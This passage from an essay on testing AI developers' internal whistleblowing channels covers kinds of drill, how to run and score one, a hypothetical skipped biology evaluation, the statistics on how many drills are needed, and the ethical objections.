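People use "drill" for exercises that show very different things.

| | Hotline test | Table-top exercise | Unannounced drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Someone opens each form, calls each number and sends a labelled test message | Managers sit in a room and talk through an invented case | A made-up concern goes through the real channel, and handlers believe it is real |
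| What it can find | Dead links, unread mailboxes, a missing deputy | Unclear authority, gaps in the procedure | Delays, softened messages, missing replies |
| What it misses | Everything after receipt | What people do when nobody is watching | Why real employees stay silent |
| Cost | Minutes | An afternoon | Several hours of handlers' time, plus some deception |
| How often | Weekly or monthly | Once or twice a year | Two to four times a year |

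The order matters because if the form doesn't load, a drill will fail at the first step without testing triage. If managers disagree during a table-top exercise about who can hold a launch, the company should settle that before it surprises anyone. OpenAI's original safety drills were closest to table-top exercises, because their stated aim was to practise default responses to foreseeable emergencies.

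### Running a drill

1. **Write the concern and the right outcome.** The auditor writes the report and agrees with the chair of the board's safety committee what should happen to it, who should see it and by when. They seal that note. The report should contain facts that a handler can check and should not accuse a real person. It should also read like a real one. Compliance officers told Soltes that his first drafts were too precise and well formatted, and he rewrote them more casually.
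2. **Choose the entry point.** Over a year the drills should cover the web form, the phone line, a named officer and an ordinary manager. Some should be anonymous and others should come from a volunteer who lends her name, since the directors in Hunton and Rose's experiment gave anonymous allegations less weight. Soltes dropped the phone for his inquiries because operators wrote down the same story so differently, and one company cut him off twice. An auditor should include the phone for exactly that reason.
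3. **Fix who may know.** Four or five people are enough: the chair, the launch manager, one person on the team whose work the report questions, one in security who can stop a leak investigation, and the hotline provider's account manager. Nobody whose decision the drill tests should be among them.
4. **Agree a stop rule.** The auditor ends the drill at once if anyone proposes to delay a real launch, tries to identify the reporter, suspects a particular colleague or wants to notify a regulator. She also ends it if a real urgent concern arrives, or when handlers have spent eight hours on it between them.
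5. **Record each handover.** For each one she notes the time, the sender, the recipient and the exact words. She takes these from the provider's log, the case system and e-mail, because asking handlers during the drill would give it away.
6. **Score the result** on the four measures below.
7. **Tell everyone involved within a day.** The company should promise beforehand that no result will affect anyone's performance review.

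The first score is arrival, marked yes or no. It is yes only if someone with power over the launch read the concern beforehand. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a person he designates decides, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. A report that reached only the advisory group would therefore score a no.

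The auditor measures time by recording the hours from sending the report to the decision, and the hours left before the launch. She measures accuracy by listing the facts that matter in the original report and counting how many were in the version the decision-maker first received. The reply scores two points if it gives the decision and the reasons, one if it gives only the decision, and none otherwise.

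The auditor then compares the decision with the sealed note. With a real concern she often can't tell whether the decision was right, because experts may disagree about the risk, but in a drill she knows the answer. She records this result separately because a warning can arrive and change nothing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that this happened with the two OpenAI employees' e-mails about test monitoring.

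### A skipped test, hour by hour

Suppose a developer must test whether each new model helps with biological weapons before releasing it. The auditor and the launch manager add a dummy release, a minor update called K-2, to the launch calendar for 4 p.m. on Friday. The checklist marks the biology test as done, but the results folder is empty. The chair of the safety committee knows about the drill because she authorised it, so she is officially away and her deputy has to decide.

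The full report reads, "The biology test for K-2 never ran. It ships Friday and the results folder is empty." The sealed note requires an urgent rating within 24 hours, a check by someone outside the evaluation team, a decision within 48 hours to hold K-2 until the test has run, and a reply with reasons before the release. All the times below are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:00 | The auditor submits the report anonymously through the web form |
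| Tuesday 13:30 | A compliance officer opens it |
| Tuesday 16:00 | The triage officer rates it urgent and notes Friday's release |
| Wednesday 10:15 | She asks the evaluation lead, who knows about the drill and answers, "I think that ran, let me check" |
| Wednesday 15:00 | Having heard nothing, she opens the folder herself and finds it empty |
| Wednesday 17:30 | She e-mails the deputy chair about "a possible gap in K-2's evaluation records" |
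| Thursday 11:00 | The deputy reads the e-mail and asks for the original report |
| Thursday 14:00 | The deputy holds the release, in writing, until the test has run |
| Friday 10:00 | The reporter receives a message: "Your concern has been addressed" |
| Friday 11:00 | The auditor ends the drill, and the launch manager deletes K-2 |

The concern arrived, and the decision matched the sealed note. The decision came after 53 hours, past the 48-hour limit but 26 hours before the release. Accuracy was poor because the e-mail to the deputy included only one of the four facts that mattered. It named the release but left out which test was involved, that the test never ran, and when the release was due. The reply scores zero because it gave neither the decision nor the reasons.

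The drill ended in the right decision, but telling the board only that would be misleading. The triage officer was right not to accept the evaluation lead's vague reassurance, but her summary described a missing safety test as a filing problem. The summary then went unread for seventeen and a half hours. The outcome depended on the deputy asking to see the original report, and another deputy might not have asked. The fixes are simple. Handlers should forward the full text of every urgent report, phone the decision-maker as well as e-mailing, and use a reply form with a space for reasons.

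Holding the dummy release was also an easier decision than holding a real one, because nobody had announced K-2 to customers and the delay cost nothing. The auditor should not test the last step by faking a problem with an important launch, since a mistake could cost the company millions and leave managers unwilling to allow another drill. A table-top exercise about a major launch, with the finance chief in the room, is a safer way to hear the arguments against a delay.

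### How many drills are enough

If a channel fails a fraction p of the time, and drills are independent, the chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 drills without a failure, this gives an upper limit of 14%, so the company may still be losing about one concern in seven. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, or 93 if one fails. At four drills a year, 59 would take nearly 15 years, by which time the staff, the software and probably the policy would have changed.

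Drills are much better at exposing a bad channel than at certifying a good one.

| Drills | Highest failure rate after a clean record | Chance of catching a channel that fails half the time | Chance of catching one that fails one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 45% | 97% | 67% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 20 | 14% | Almost certain | 99% |

One drill is enough to expose a channel that never delivers anything, and five drills will usually expose a channel that works half the time. After that, an auditor learns more from reading the handovers than from counting successes, because even a successful drill can show where the message weakened, as with K-2.

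The formula also assumes that the drills resemble the concerns the company cares about. If 15 of the 20 drills were routine and five involved concerns that threatened a launch, the clean record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% for launch-threatening concerns, which managers are most tempted to mishandle. If all 20 drills go to the same conscientious officer, the results mostly show how well that officer handles concerns.

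Hotline tests are easier to run in sufficient numbers. Testing the web form weekly yields 59 tests in a little over a year, but they can show only that the form works.

### Objections

Drills deceive people who have done nothing wrong. Soltes faced this problem when he tested companies' channels as an outsider. His university's ethics board decided that he was studying firms, not human subjects, but the university's lawyers worried about fraudulent misrepresentation. He therefore wrote his inquiries as questions about things that might happen, never plainly claimed to be an employee, and agreed not to name the companies. A company testing its own channel has an easier case because its board can consent on its behalf, though the individual handlers still haven't consented. The best answer is to tell all staff that drills happen a few times a year, without giving dates, and to deceive only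 people whose job is to handle reports.

Drills also take up investigators' time and can lead to wasted work. One company that received Soltes's question about invoices replied that it had hired an outside forensics expert to investigate, even though he had worded the inquiries to make a costly investigation unlikely. An auditor inside the company can prevent this by watching the case and stopping it, which Soltes could not do. With the eight-hour limit, four drills a year would take at most 32 hours of handlers' time.

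Handlers may recognise a drill, and if they do, they will probably handle it better than usual and make the company look better than it is. The worse danger is that they mistake a real report for a drill and give it less attention. The company needs a rule that every report is treated as real until the auditor says otherwise, and she should never reveal whether a report is a drill before the exercise ends. Afterwards she should ask each handler when, if ever, they became suspicious, and exclude from the count any drill that somebody spotted early.

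Some staff may trust the channel less once they know that it carries fake reports. An engineer might worry that handlers will dismiss her report as an exercise. A company can limit this loss of trust by publishing drill results internally, including failures. Admitting that a report sat unread for seventeen hours, for example, is more convincing than a poster about speaking up. The company must also keep real reporters out of its drills. If the security team practised tracing anonymous authors on genuine reports, or staff suspected that it did, the harm to the channel would outweigh anything the company learned.

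Drills can't measure fear of reporting, because a simulated reporter risks nothing. They also begin at intake, so they don't test whether a real engineer would notice a problem and decide to speak. Planting a flaw in a test log to see whether anyone reports it might cover those stages, but it would deceive the people the channel should protect, and anyone who saw the flaw and kept quiet would have to worry that the company knew. Confidential interviews and surveys are a better way to find out why people stay silent. If the channel passes every drill but a survey still finds engineers who held back a concern, the company should look for the cause in how managers treat people who speak up, because repairing the form or the triage rota won't help.
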